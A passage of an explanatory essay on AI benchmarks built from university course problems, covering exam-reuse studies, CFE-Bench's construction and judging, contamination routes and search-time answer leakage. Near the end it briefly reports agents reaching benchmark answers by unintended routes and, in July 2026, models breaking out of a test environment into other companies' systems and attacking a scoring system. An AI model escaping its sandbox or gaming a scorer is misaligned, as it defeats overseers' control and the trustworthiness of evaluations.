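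The Canadian results suggest the opposite. Joncas and colleagues tracked 1,629 reused questions across exams taken by five cohorts, 972 students in all. The school never officially disclosed the questions, but the average share of correct answers rose from 79.8% at first use to 85.2% at the fourth. Only 83 questions were used a fourth time, so these averages cover different sets of questions, but the average for those 83 alone also rose, from 78.1% to 84.9%. Mean discrimination fell from 0.17 to 0.14, although questions used only twice showed no significant drop.

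Appelhaus and colleagues attribute the disagreement over discrimination partly to the Canadian study's index, which they say reacts more strongly when items get easier. But Joncas and colleagues report that they also used a correlation, in a version that excludes the item itself from the total. A more likely explanation is that the schools differed in who had access to old questions. Everyone at the Charité could get the same papers. If questions circulate privately, some weak students will know answers that some strong students don't, and discrimination will fall.

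Other medical exams show the same rise in correct answers. Selvi examined 11,500 items at one faculty in *Should Items and Answer Keys of Small-Scale Exams Be Published?* and found that repeated items were easier than at first use. More students passed when the share of repeated items was higher. In Warsaw, 57% of the repeated questions were easier the second time, but 32% were harder, so much of the year-to-year change is noise.

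### Seeing a question and knowing its answer

Several smaller studies found little or no effect, but most of them tested people who had seen the questions without being given the answers. Wood's *The effect of reused questions on repeat examinees* (2009) followed 130 people retaking an exam with 26 items they had seen before. According to Appelhaus and colleagues, the examinees did no better on those items than on unfamiliar ones.

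*The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015) reports a larger test of the same thing, with 988 doctors who sat the American family medicine exam twice in a year. The two versions had 99 questions in common. The doctors' general ability improved, but the extra gain on the repeated questions was less than one percentage point. About 15% of the repeated questions went from wrong to right, and about 11% from right to wrong. This may be partly because people stick to their mistakes. Babcock and Siegel, in *Reinstatement Candidate Credentialing Exam Performance*, cite earlier work in which candidates who missed a question twice chose the same wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

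In *Reutilization of multiple-choice questions*, Herskovic (1999) discussed every question thoroughly with his paediatrics students after the test, then reused 197 of them with later classes. A quarter of the questions became harder, a fifth became easier and 55% stayed the same. But according to Appelhaus and colleagues, the students had no copies to keep, so later classes had to rely on what earlier students remembered. Answers discussed aloud seem much less likely to reach later classes than a printed paper with an answer key.

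Publishing exam questions does little harm if nobody reuses them. In 2012, South Korea began releasing all the questions and answers from its medical licensing exam, and the examiners did not reuse the released questions. *Effects of test item disclosure on medical licensing examination* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2017) compared the exams before and after the change. According to Appelhaus and colleagues, it found no significant change in performance or pass rates.

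### The size of the item bank

Memorising a given number of old questions helps a student less when the exam draws on a larger bank. The Charité's bank holds more than 20,000 items, of which roughly 2,000 could appear in any one exam. If an exam takes 80 questions from those 2,000, a student who has memorised the answers to 200 of them can expect to recognise eight. If only 400 questions could appear, the same student could expect to recognise 40.

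Appelhaus and colleagues therefore expect disclosure to do more damage at schools with smaller question banks. Examiners with a small bank also have to reuse each question sooner. In the Canadian exams, between 25% and 60% of the questions were old, and the same question could appear two years running. That may be why those questions became easier without official disclosure.

If a question bank is large enough, examiners can publish all of it. Panczyk and colleagues note that a Dutch medical test has more than 10,000 items in the public domain. A student who learned all of those would have learned a good deal of medicine. Most university courses have far fewer problems. Ten years of final exams with seven problems each make 70 problems, which a diligent student could work through in two weeks.

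### Where the comparison with AI models fails

For AI models, as for the students in these studies, it matters a great deal whether the answer was available along with the question, although Xu and colleagues found that models can gain something from questions alone.

A large question bank protects an exam because students have limited time and memory, but its size matters much less for AI models. At 100 words each, the Charité's 20,000 items would come to two million words, which is tiny for a training run, so a developer could include the whole archive without noticing. A model may not retain a given item, but models do seem to retain a lot of specialised text. When Chandra and colleagues turned off web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. One problem used notation that a person could only have understood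 by looking up the paper it came from. The team concluded that the models had memorised large parts of the research literature, although they ran each test only once.

Reused problems also rank models less reliably than they rank students. The Charité gave every student the same papers, and the items still separated strong students from weak ones. AI developers train on different collections of text, so an old exam may be in one model's training data and missing from another's. In the *BenchMarker* results, contaminated items were worse at separating models, the opposite of what happened with disclosed items at the Charité.

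Teachers can also wait before reusing a question. Panczyk and colleagues suggest two or three years, by which time most of the students who saw it have moved on. Waiting doesn't work with AI models if the question and its solution are on the web, because developers can collect the same page again for every new model.

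## How benchmarks are built from course material

To turn a course problem into a benchmark item, a curator has to choose it, check it, and store its answer in a form a program can mark. Gao and colleagues describe how they did this for CFE-Bench.

### From course pages to 449 items

The team collected exams, quizzes and homework sets that instructors had posted on public web pages. They prioritized multi-step problems with checkable answers, such as a number or a formula. They left out yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and anything that needs a physical experiment.

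These rules would exclude much of a typical university exam. A question such as "Show that the block's speed is √(2gh)" states the answer, so only the argument is left to mark. Sketches, designs and short essays have no single value to compare. CFE-Bench therefore covers only course problems that have a definite result.

Next, the team made notation and units consistent and removed duplicate and ambiguous problems, partly by having a language model compare problems for similarity. This comparison finds duplicates within the collection, but not copies of a problem elsewhere on the web.

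Seventeen reviewers with at least a master's degree then went through the problems, discarding any that were too simple and confirming that the rest had a well-defined answer. They also checked a step-by-step version of each solution, which the team later used to study models' mistakes. The work took 945 hours, or about two hours for each problem kept. The actual time spent on each of those problems was lower, because the total includes work on discarded ones. The solutions to the kept problems alone had nearly 5,000 steps to check.

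Problems with images went through another filter. The team dropped those that a solver could answer without the picture, for example when the text of a circuit problem already lists every component and how they connect. They also dropped problems where a model got every intermediate step right without the picture. This second check compares the model's answers with the stored ones, so a problem with a mistake in its stored answers tends to stay in the benchmark. Problems with wrong stored answers also got through the filtering for Humanity's Last Exam, on a larger scale.

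The final set has 449 problems: 305 text problems and 144 with images. They cover more than 20 subjects, but 283 are in physics or mathematics. Another 44 are in electrical engineering, 23 of the text problems are in economics, and 22 of the problems with images are in mechanical engineering. Many of the remaining subjects have only a few problems each, so the overall score mostly measures performance in physics and mathematics.

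### Marking by named variables

In one of the text problems, a heavy block of mass M slides at speed V₀ towards a much lighter puck of mass m, which is at rest a distance L from a wall. After the block hits it, the puck bounces back and forth between the wall and the block, faster each time, until the block stops and turns round. The solver has to find how close the block gets to the wall if every collision conserves kinetic energy.

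A solution sheet on a Harvard website, Harvard's physics department's *Block and bouncing ball* (2003), works through essentially the same problem, with a ball in place of the puck. Suppose a collision at distance ℓ from the wall leaves the block moving at speed V and the puck at speed v. The two travel a combined distance of 2ℓ before they meet again, so their next collision is at distance

ℓ′ = ℓ(v − V) / (v + V)

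An elastic collision preserves the relative speed of the two objects, so v + V = v′ − V′, where v′ and V′ are the speeds after the next collision. Substituting this gives

ℓ′(v′ − V′) = ℓ(v − V)

The product of the distance and the difference in speeds is therefore the same after every collision. After the first one, the puck moves at about 2V₀ and the block still moves at about V₀, so the product is LV₀. At the closest point, the block has almost stopped and the puck has all the energy, so the puck's speed is V₀√(M/m). The closest distance is then L√(m/M). A block 10,000 times as heavy as the puck would get as close as L/100 after about 79 collisions.

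CFE-Bench stores the answer to this problem as a variable named x of type "formula", described as the minimum distance between the block and the wall, with the value L√(m/M). A small OpenAI model acts as the judge. It first searches the response for a value that fits the description, and records "null" if it can't find one. It then compares the extracted value with the stored one and accepts equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. If a problem asks for several values, the response counts as correct only if all of them are right.

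The program doesn't check how the model reached its answer. In the block problem, the solver is supposed to analyse each collision explicitly, but a model that recalls the formula still gets full credit. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of school exams, a judge also checks the reasoning for errors. This costs more, and the judge has to decide what counts as an error in a long argument.

Even a one-line answer can be hard to mark. L√(m/M) is an approximation that holds when the puck is much lighter than the block. The exact minimum depends on the details of the last few collisions and lies between L√(m/(M + m)) and L√(m/M). For a block 10,000 times as heavy as the puck, these differ by 0.005%. A model could reasonably give either formula, but the two don't simplify to the same value, which is what the judge is instructed to check.

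The instructions also seem to conflict over units. In the first step, the judge strips the units from any numerical answer. In the second, it is supposed to accept 100 cm as equal to 1 m, but by then it may have only the numbers 100 and 1. This would not be a problem if the variable description named the unit or the judge rechecked the question. A curator who reuses this method should still store the unit with the value.

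### How well the judge agrees with experts

Gao and colleagues tested the method on answers that one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave to the 305 text problems. They compared the judge's labels with those of experts, who marked each response as correct or incorrect. They also tried giving the judge the whole response instead of an extracted value, and then the whole reference solution as well. The error counts below are averages over repeated runs.

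| What the judge compares | Agreement with experts | Correct responses marked wrong | Wrong responses marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted values with stored values | 98.0% | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| Whole response with stored values | 96.7% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Whole response with whole reference solution | 89.7% | 11 | 20.5 |

Comparing whole solutions produced by far the most errors, mostly in the model's favour. The team suggest that fluent writing or a long run of correct steps before a wrong result can sway a judge. On balance, this method would have raised the model's score by about 3 points, whereas the variable method would have lowered it by about 1 point. Most of the improvement came from replacing the reference solution with a stored value. Extracting the model's value first made the judge stricter, which removed most of the remaining undeserved marks but also a few that the model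 had earned.

An error of 1 point matters little for the leader, which was 19 questions ahead of the runner-up, but it matters more for the second and third models, which were only two questions apart. The test also covered only one model and no image problems, and a model that lays out its answers unusually could lose more marks.

It is also unclear whether the experts looked at the reference solutions while labelling. If they worked out for themselves whether each response was right, their high agreement with the judge is evidence that the reference solutions are correct. The judge and the expert would disagree whenever the reference solution was wrong and the model was right, and there were only about six disagreements of any kind. But if the experts marked against the reference solutions, they could have repeated any mistakes in them.

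### The February 2026 scores

The table shows the share of problems that eight of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Developer | Text | Images | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 64.92% | 48.61% | 59.69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | Google | 58.69% | 48.61% | 55.46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | Google | 58.03% | 48.61% | 55.01% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 51.15% | 43.75% | 48.78% |
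| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 52.79% | 36.81% | 47.66% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 48.52% | 45.14% | 47.44% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 47.54% | 29.17% | 41.65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 19.67% | 9.72% | 16.48% |

The leader's entire advantage over the runner-up came from the text problems. The three Gemini models each solved 70 of the 144 image problems. With so few items, each image score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the image problems barely distinguish the top five models.

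The overall ranking also depends on the mix of problems. Claude Opus 4.6 answered five more text questions correctly than GPT-5.2 but ten fewer image questions. If the team had found more text problems and fewer with diagrams, the two models could have swapped places.

Models often got part of a problem right. When the team gave credit for each correct variable, the top model's score rose from 59.69% to 66.04%, and most of the other models in the table gained a similar amount. A student would normally get marks for such partial answers, and also for sound working that ends in a small mistake.

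All of these models are now old, so the scores reflect what models could do in early 2026 more than what current models can do.

### Where the steps go wrong

To find out why Gemini 3 Flash failed, Gao and colleagues split each reference solution into about 11 small questions with checkable answers. On problems the model had got wrong, they gave it all the earlier steps with their answers and asked for the next one. For the text problems, its accuracy on that next step was usually 80–90%. Giving the model a single intermediate answer could help nearly as much as giving it a long series of the small questions without answers. They conclude that the model can handle most individual steps but struggles to derive correct intermediate results and carry them through a long solution.

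A simpler explanation could also fit the numbers: small errors add up. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete only about 17% of 11-step solutions. It would then fail most long problems even with no special difficulty linking the steps. Some late steps also reveal the final result. In an example about the current through a short circuit, the answers to the tenth step and to the whole problem are both zero.

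The team also find that the model's text solutions average 12.2 steps, against 10.7 for the instructors', which they call inefficient. But step counts depend on how finely someone divides a solution, and the last two steps of the short-circuit example state the same result. A difference of one or two steps is therefore weak evidence of inefficiency.

### Whether the classroom's corrections carry over

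The argument for CFE-Bench depends on years of teaching having removed errors from its items. That is true of an item only if classes have used it several times, someone has noticed any mistakes, the instructor has corrected them, and the version the team found online is the corrected one.

Gao and colleagues don't report how often any of the 449 items was used. The set could include both an exam question that twelve students saw once and a homework problem used in a large class for twenty years. They also don't give any student results, so readers can't look up an item's difficulty coefficient or discrimination. If every model gets a problem wrong, a user can't check whether good students got it right.

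Course web pages keep old material. An instructor who finds a sign error may fix next year's exam but leave this year's posted solution unchanged. A curator who collects problems from the web could easily pick up the uncorrected copy, especially if it has the most complete worked answer.

The team changed the items again before adding them to the benchmark. It rewrote notation and units, and people annotated each answer as one or more variables. Most of these changes were probably harmless, but no class has used the new versions. Some would count as new questions at the Canadian medical school that treats a significantly modified question as new. Much of CFE-Bench's reliability must therefore come from its paid reviewers, and anyone writing new questions could also hire reviewers.

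The team removed ambiguous problems and had reviewers look closely at the rest, but the paper gives only the number of problems they kept. If they had also published how many they collected and how many they rejected or corrected because of a mistake, readers could compare that rate with the error rate in GSM8K. A low rate would be good evidence for the team's argument that classroom use removes errors.

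A better reason for confidence is that six of the instructors approved the use of their materials and verified the corresponding problems and solutions. A lecturer who has marked a problem knows how students misread it, while an outside reviewer has to guess. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 449 items came from these six.

CFE-Bench doesn't give a source for each item. One of its six instructors is Kevin Zhou, whose public website has a series of handouts for the Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. One handout, *Mechanics IV*, covers oscillations, and Zhou also posts worked solutions. It is unknown whether any CFE-Bench items come from these handouts. If some do, students used them for practice rather than in a graded exam, and may have had less reason to dispute a doubtful answer.

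Publishing a benchmark could lead to further corrections, with researchers reporting errors as students did when the problems were used in courses. The data and code for CFE-Bench are public, so anyone can report a mistake. OpenTrain AI, a website that tracks code for research papers, lists the repository's last update as February 2026, the month the benchmark appeared. If the listing is current, nobody has corrected the public copy since.

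### What a score of 60% means

Gao and colleagues conclude from the scores that strong results on popular benchmarks don't imply robust reasoning at classroom level. That conclusion is too strong, because CFE-Bench is harder than the courses it draws on. If four of an exam's ten questions are easy, a model that solves those four and half of the others would get 70%. If a curator removed the easy questions, the same answers would score 50%.

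A fair comparison with students would use whole exams. *LiveK12Bench* has models complete full school test papers under exam-like constraints, then combines the marks into an exam score. It also adds new questions from real exams, whereas some other benchmarks generate artificial ones. A university version would need the marking scheme and the class's results, and few course pages include either.

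The cap on reasoning length is another reason the scores may be too low. Many models write out long reasoning before answering, and the team limited this to 16,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Students have a time limit too, but the instructor sets the question with that limit in mind. The paper doesn't report how often models reached the cap. If they reached it often, some of the failures would show only that the model had to stop early.

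The token cap could also affect the study of individual steps. A model that receives an intermediate answer has less left to work out and needs fewer tokens to finish, so some of the benefit of a hint might come from the tokens it saves. Running the same problems with a higher cap would show whether this is the case, with little extra work.

Scores could also be too high, because some models may have seen the problems in training. The team took the problems from public pages but report no test for contamination. The block problem, which the team use as an example, has a Harvard solution dated 20 January 2003 with the same formula as the benchmark's answer key. A model that has learned the formula from that page, or from one of the many other places this well-known puzzle could appear, can answer without analysing any collisions.

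The leading model's 40% failure rate doesn't rule out that it remembered some answers, because models don't retain everything in their training data and the solutions to some items may never have been online. Its score of 59.69% could include many remembered answers or very few, and a reader can't tell which from accuracy alone.

### Four other ways to use a course

Other teams have also drawn on teaching materials but avoided taking problems from public pages. *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to CFE-Bench. It has 1,100 open-ended university mathematics problems from unpublished teaching materials. The problems cover six subjects, and about a fifth include an image. Before the release, students had access to the materials, but the problems could not have entered a model's training data from an ordinary course page.

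*U-MATH* also supports the case for careful marking. It includes a second dataset that tests how well language models judge solutions, and the best judge in the first version of the paper reached an F1 score of 80%. F1 combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are accepted. CFE-Bench's judge had an F1 score of 90% when it compared whole solutions and 98% when it compared extracted values. The two benchmarks used different problems and judges, so the gap between their scores doesn't show which method is better, but 80% is low enough to distort a close ranking.

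*HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) consists of 211 new problems that students and instructors in a graduate applied mathematics course at Harvard wrote as part of the course. Many require an approximate solution to an equation that has no exact one. The students tested their problems on several models, looked for weaknesses, and made the problems harder. They also checked each other's solutions and compared their answers with numerical results from a computer.

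Numerical checks can catch errors that a whole class would make. For example, a short simulation of a pendulum swinging from 60° would reveal in minutes the mistake of using the small-angle approximation. These checks work only for problems with a numerical answer that a computer can find independently, but many physics and engineering problems are of this kind.

Testing problems on models while writing them favours problems with wrong reference answers, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam does, although the numerical checks should catch many of those. The students also had to send unpublished problems to the companies that run the models. Whether a company could later train on them depends on its terms of use.

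A third approach uses real exams that a university has not published. Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams with Minimal Contamination*. Their benchmark, UNED-ACCESS 2024, has 1,003 multiple-choice questions from entrance-level exams at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. The questions were in Spanish, and people translated them into English. The university had never released the questions, so candidates could not have downloaded them from an official page, though they could have remembered some.

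The fourth example, sys-intelligence's *SysEduBench*, covers courses on computer systems, where students learn to build software such as operating systems. Its SysExam part uses closed-book university exams with multiple-choice, true/false and written questions. Its SysLab part gives a model a programming assignment from a course and lets it write and debug code in an isolated environment. Together, they can show whether a model that passes the exam can also build the system the exam covers.

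Unlike CFE-Bench, SysLab also reuses the course's marking, grading the model's code with the test programs that course staff wrote for students. This is an advantage because students would very probably have complained if a test had rejected working code, so classroom use has checked both the assignment and the program that marks it. A model might still find a way to pass the tests without solving the assignment, which instructors may never have needed to prevent.

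sys-intelligence also separates items by how carefully people have checked them. Tasks in the verified collection have a working solution and a reviewer's approval, and the team have tried them on several models. Instructors can add tasks to a community collection after lighter checks, without several reviewers. Results from both appear on the leaderboard, so a reader who wants only the best-checked tasks has to look at which collection a score comes from. A separate private repository holds exams and labs that instructors want to keep confidential.

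The table compares who checked the items and who could have seen them before the benchmark came out.

| Benchmark | Source | Who checked the items | Who could have seen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE-Bench | Public course pages | Instructors and 17 paid or recruited reviewers | Anyone |
| U-MATH | Unpublished teaching materials | Teachers and the benchmark's team | Students and staff |
| HARDMath2 | New problems by a class | Classmates and instructors, with numerical checks | The class, and companies whose models it tested |
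| UNED-ACCESS 2024 | Unreleased entrance exams | University staff | Candidates and staff |
| SysEduBench, public part | University exams and labs | Course staff, plus reviewers for the verified tasks | Students, and anyone if the course had posted them |

None of these teams reports how many errors students had found in the items, so the table can't show which source is the most reliable. It does suggest that a benchmark builder can get material that was used in class but never posted publicly by asking a university for it. Few people could have seen such an exam, and few of them would have had a complete copy with answers.

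### A private exam that ranked models like a public one

Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested whether keeping an exam private changes the ranking of models. They gave the same models the private questions in UNED-ACCESS 2024 and a comparable selection from MMLU, which is public and heavily exposed. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98, where 1 would mean that one set predicts the other perfectly. The researchers suggest that contamination affects all the models to a similar degree.

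The result fits that explanation, but it would look the same if contamination had hardly affected any of the models. If every model gained 10 points on MMLU from having seen the questions, the correlation would not change. Comparing average scores on the two tests wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because one test may be easier.

Similar models can also change order between two tests whose scores have a correlation of 0.98. The study included small models as well as the largest ones, and almost any reasonable test will rank a very weak model below a very strong one. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a model's score on one test would typically differ by about 3 points from the score predicted from the other test. That barely affects a ranking that runs from 40% to 90%, but it could easily reverse the order of two leading models that are 2 points apart.

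The public questions were therefore about as good as the private ones for roughly ranking the models available in 2024. The correlation is little help in choosing between two of the best models, because a small difference in what each had seen in training could determine which ranks higher.

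## How course problems reach training data

Two developers can end up with the same course problem in their training data without looking for it. One may have copied a professor's web page, while the other may have bought an archive of homework answers that includes the problem. Both could have done so years before anyone put the problem in a benchmark.

### Course pages and web crawls

A crawler is a program that visits web pages, saves copies and follows their links to other pages. If an instructor posts a problem sheet on an open page, a crawler can save it, and deleting the page at the end of term doesn't remove the saved copy. The Harvard solution to the block-and-wall problem is dated January 2003, so crawlers may have had more than twenty years to find it.

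Li and colleagues found thousands of exam questions in Common Crawl, most of them with answers. The evidence that solution sheets reach training data is weaker. Instructors often post them as PDFs, and software that extracts the text can scramble equations, so L√(m/M) might come out as "L m M". The questions and solutions are also often in separate files, and a line such as "3. 9.9 m/s" teaches a model very little without the question. Developers have very probably collected many solution sheets, but not all of them in a usable form.

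Many instructors keep their course material behind a login, which stops an ordinary crawler, but students can still copy a question and ask for help elsewhere.

### Students and homework-help sites

Students send questions to Chegg, a company that sells homework help, and its experts write answers. A problem that the instructor never posted can therefore end up in a company's archive with a worked solution. In an interview with Fore and Suarez (*Chegg got its “ass kicked” by AI*, 2023), Nathan Schultz, then Chegg's chief operating officer, claimed that the company had 90 million questions and answers checked by people. He called such pairs one of the best kinds of training data.

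This kind of contamination can occasionally lower a score, because the answer in the archive comes from Chegg's expert, who may disagree with the instructor. If the expert applies the small-angle formula to a pendulum swinging from 60°, a model could learn the wrong period and lose a mark on a benchmark that uses the correct period.

Some of these answers are also on the open web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an AI agent reading the answer to a medical exam question on a Chegg page. Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) lists it among the companies that have sued over scraping, the automated copying of web content. The allegations in the suit don't establish that Google trained a model on Chegg's answers.

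Homework-help sites clearly collect course problems, since that is their business. Whether they hold any particular benchmark item is usually unknown to outsiders.

### Archives for sale

Chegg has also licensed question-and-answer pairs from its archive to two of the world's ten largest technology companies, it told investors in May 2025 (Chegg, 2025). It reported $4 million of revenue from the deals in the first quarter and expected another $7 million in the second. The deals covered less than 5% of its library and were non-exclusive, so Chegg could license the same pairs to other companies. If the library still held about 90 million pairs, 5% would be 4.5 million, or about 10,000 times the number of problems in CFE-Bench.

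Licensing was a small part of the company's business. Chegg (2026) reported total revenue of $376.9 million for 2025, down 39% from 2024, and its executives did not mention licensing in their prepared remarks in February 2026. But in May 2026 Chegg announced a move into AI model training. It offered AI developers a network of experts to help train and evaluate models, along with its academic content, which it said included "millions" of step-by-step solutions. The company said it already had customers among the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large American technology companies.

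All of this comes from Chegg, which has an obvious interest in making its data sound valuable. Its account is good evidence that the sales took place, but Chegg has not named the buyers, and the buyers have not said which problems they received or how they used them. Any problems they did use for training would probably have been better organized than those in a crawled PDF, because each question was already matched to its answer.

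### Why good test items make good training data

Buyers want such pairs partly for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model tries the block problem eight times. A program compares each final formula with the stored answer and gives a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one common method, the program then subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts, r̄, from the reward for each attempt:

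A = r − r̄

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an A of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore want problems that their model solves only some of the time, much as benchmark curators want questions that distinguish between models.

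The two groups also have the same reasons to avoid certain questions. Gao and colleagues left yes/no questions out of CFE-Bench. Such questions are also a problem in training, because a model that guesses will earn the reward half the time, however bad its reasoning. Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys would penalise good reasoning in training, as they do in tests.

This kind of training needs only a question and a final value, not a worked solution. CFE-Bench publishes both for every problem, so anyone who downloads it has a small training set. The value can stay in the checking program and may never be shown to the model as text. The model can still learn to produce it, because only attempts that end with that value earn the reward.

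### Datasets harvested from the web

Researchers also build training sets by searching the web for educational questions. *NaturalReasoning* (2025) describes how the makers of WebInstruct, one such set, trained a simple classifier on quiz websites and used it to find similar pages in Common Crawl. They extracted 13 million questions, and the responses come from language models. A course problem collected this way may keep its wording but lose the instructor's solution.

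*NaturalReasoning* is a dataset of 2.8 million questions that a language model wrote based on text from the web. If that text were a solution sheet for the block problem, the new question might be a variant with a ball and two walls, or almost the same problem. It could have the same method and answer as the original but different wording.

Developers then combine these collections. The question pool for *Logics-STEM* (2026), a training project for reasoning in science and mathematics, draws on more than twenty datasets, including *NaturalReasoning*. A problem could therefore go from a course page to Common Crawl, then to *NaturalReasoning*, and then to *Logics-STEM*, without the project's team knowing which course it came from. The team discards questions that are incomplete, unsolvable or missing an image, much as a benchmark curator would.

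The same pool includes several benchmarks, among them GPQA-Main, the larger set that contains the GPQA Diamond questions, and JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It also includes GSM8K, but that alone doesn't imply a leak because GSM8K, unlike GPQA, has a separate portion intended for training. A list of sources also doesn't prove that a model trained on the test items, since a developer can filter them out before training.

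This filtering, known as decontamination, usually compares the training data with known benchmarks and deletes the matches. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that removing exact copies can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and text other models generated from the items. They don't measure how often this happens, but the *NaturalReasoning* method shows how it could happen.

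Course problems can also enter training data before a benchmark uses them, when developers have nothing to check the data against. WebInstruct, *NaturalReasoning* and *Logics-STEM* all came out before CFE-Bench, so even a careful team would have had no reason to remove a homework problem that CFE-Bench later used.

### Copies of a released benchmark

Once a curator releases a benchmark, other people copy it. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that users had uploaded publicly readable copies of Humanity's Last Exam, with answers, to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. Curators can restrict access to a dataset there, but anyone they admit can upload it again without the restriction.

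Copies also spread beyond research sites. Wang and colleagues found that exam-preparation websites, forums and social platforms often redistribute the questions in MedQA and MedMCQA, two benchmarks made from medical exams. Questions from newer benchmarks had appeared in research papers and online discussions. Such copies do reach models, as the training data for Olmo 3 contains exact copies of ZebraLogic items.

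A derived dataset can also contain many versions of each question. MetaMathQA has 395,000 questions, which a language model produced by rewriting about 15,000 problems from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. That is about 26 versions per problem on average. If a test item entered such a process by mistake, deleting the original afterwards would leave most of its versions in place.

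### Questions sent to a provider

Most people who test a commercial model send each question to the developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that the developer could log the questions and later train on them. Server logs can keep the full text of every question. This route is plausible, but the paper gives no example of a developer using it. Even if a developer's terms forbid it, the developer could break them or make a mistake.

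The log would normally contain the questions without the answers. But if the tester uses a commercial model as a judge, as CFE-Bench does, that model's provider also receives the correct answers. For an unpublished exam, it would be safer to run the judge on the tester's own computers, or to use an ordinary program to compare simple numerical answers.

### What secrecy can still prevent

| Route | What usually arrives | Can it operate before a curator chooses the problem? | Evidence |
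|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | A question, often with its answer | Yes | Documented for exam questions, very likely for solution PDFs |
| Homework-help sites | A question with an expert's answer | Yes | Documented in general, but rarely for a given item |
| Licensed archives | Matched questions and answers | Yes | Chegg reports sales, but how buyers used the data is unknown |
| Harvested datasets | A question, perhaps reworded, with a new answer | Yes | Documented |
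| Copies of a benchmark | The exact item with its answer | No | Documented |
| Server logs | The exact question, and the answer if a hosted model is the judge | No | Plausible |

Keeping a benchmark private does not block the first four routes. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) regard tests built from published material as contaminated from the moment of creation. They distinguish a leak of the item from a leak of its source by asking whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the leak. It would not have done so for a problem copied from a public course page, even if the page and the benchmark match word for word. To avoid the leak, the curator would have had to choose a different problem.

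### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can also look up an answer during the test. The lookup doesn't change the model, so it isn't a leak into training data, and the advantage disappears when the tester turns off web access. Angulo and colleagues want testers to report web access for each run, because a benchmark's curator can't know what tools later users will give a model.

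In 2025, Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity and found that the agents retrieved copies of about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from Hugging Face. When the team blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions in the benchmarks they studied fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole HLE score would be about half a point, which matters mainly when two models are almost tied.

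Leaks can be much more common on older exams. Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web in several rounds, on MedMCQA questions and found that it came across the answers to nearly a quarter of them. Its accuracy rose from 72% without web access to 87% with it, and was about 95% on the questions whose answers it came across. If its accuracy on those questions would otherwise have been 72%, the leaks account for roughly 5 of the 15 percentage points it gained, and ordinary research could explain the rest.

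Some of the paper's other figures make the effect of leaked answers look larger than it is. On MedQA, the agent's accuracy rose from 7.7% just before it found an answer to 89.7% just afterwards. The first figure is so low because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't yet given an answer. Without web access, it scored 89% on the full test. They also report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, although the agent found answers to only three of those questions. Unless their detector missed some, exposed answers can explain at most 2 points of that increase.

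A model that finds an answer online would often have got the question right anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it. Anthropic rechecked the results of a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and found that they had solved 11 problems in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, the agents still got eight right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

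Testers can block known copies of a benchmark, but this works less well for course problems. Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages published before the benchmark. That removes later copies but would leave the Harvard solution sheet available to an agent working on the block problem. Restricting an agent to trusted sources can also leave answers available. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources, found answers to none of the 100 MedQA questions but to 78% of the PubMedQA questions it was given. PubMedQA's questions come from the research articles that Valyu searches.

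The simplest solution for a test of physics reasoning is to turn off web access, which is normally enough, although a capable agent may be able to get round it. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test with relaxed safety settings broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded the models had been attacking the scoring system.

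## What earlier exposure does to a model's score

Training a model on test items can raise its score on them by 50 points or not at all. Researchers measure the effect by planting test items in the training data, then comparing the model's accuracy on those items with its accuracy on similar items they kept out. Each experiment requires training at least one model, so most of the models are small, and the exact gains don't transfer to a commercial model. But the experiments show what makes the gain larger or smaller.

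### Copies and model size

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of four sizes on web text that contained questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, following a common rule of thumb. The researchers inserted some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, at random points in the text, and left out another 10,000.

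| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | After 4 copies | After 12 copies | After 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
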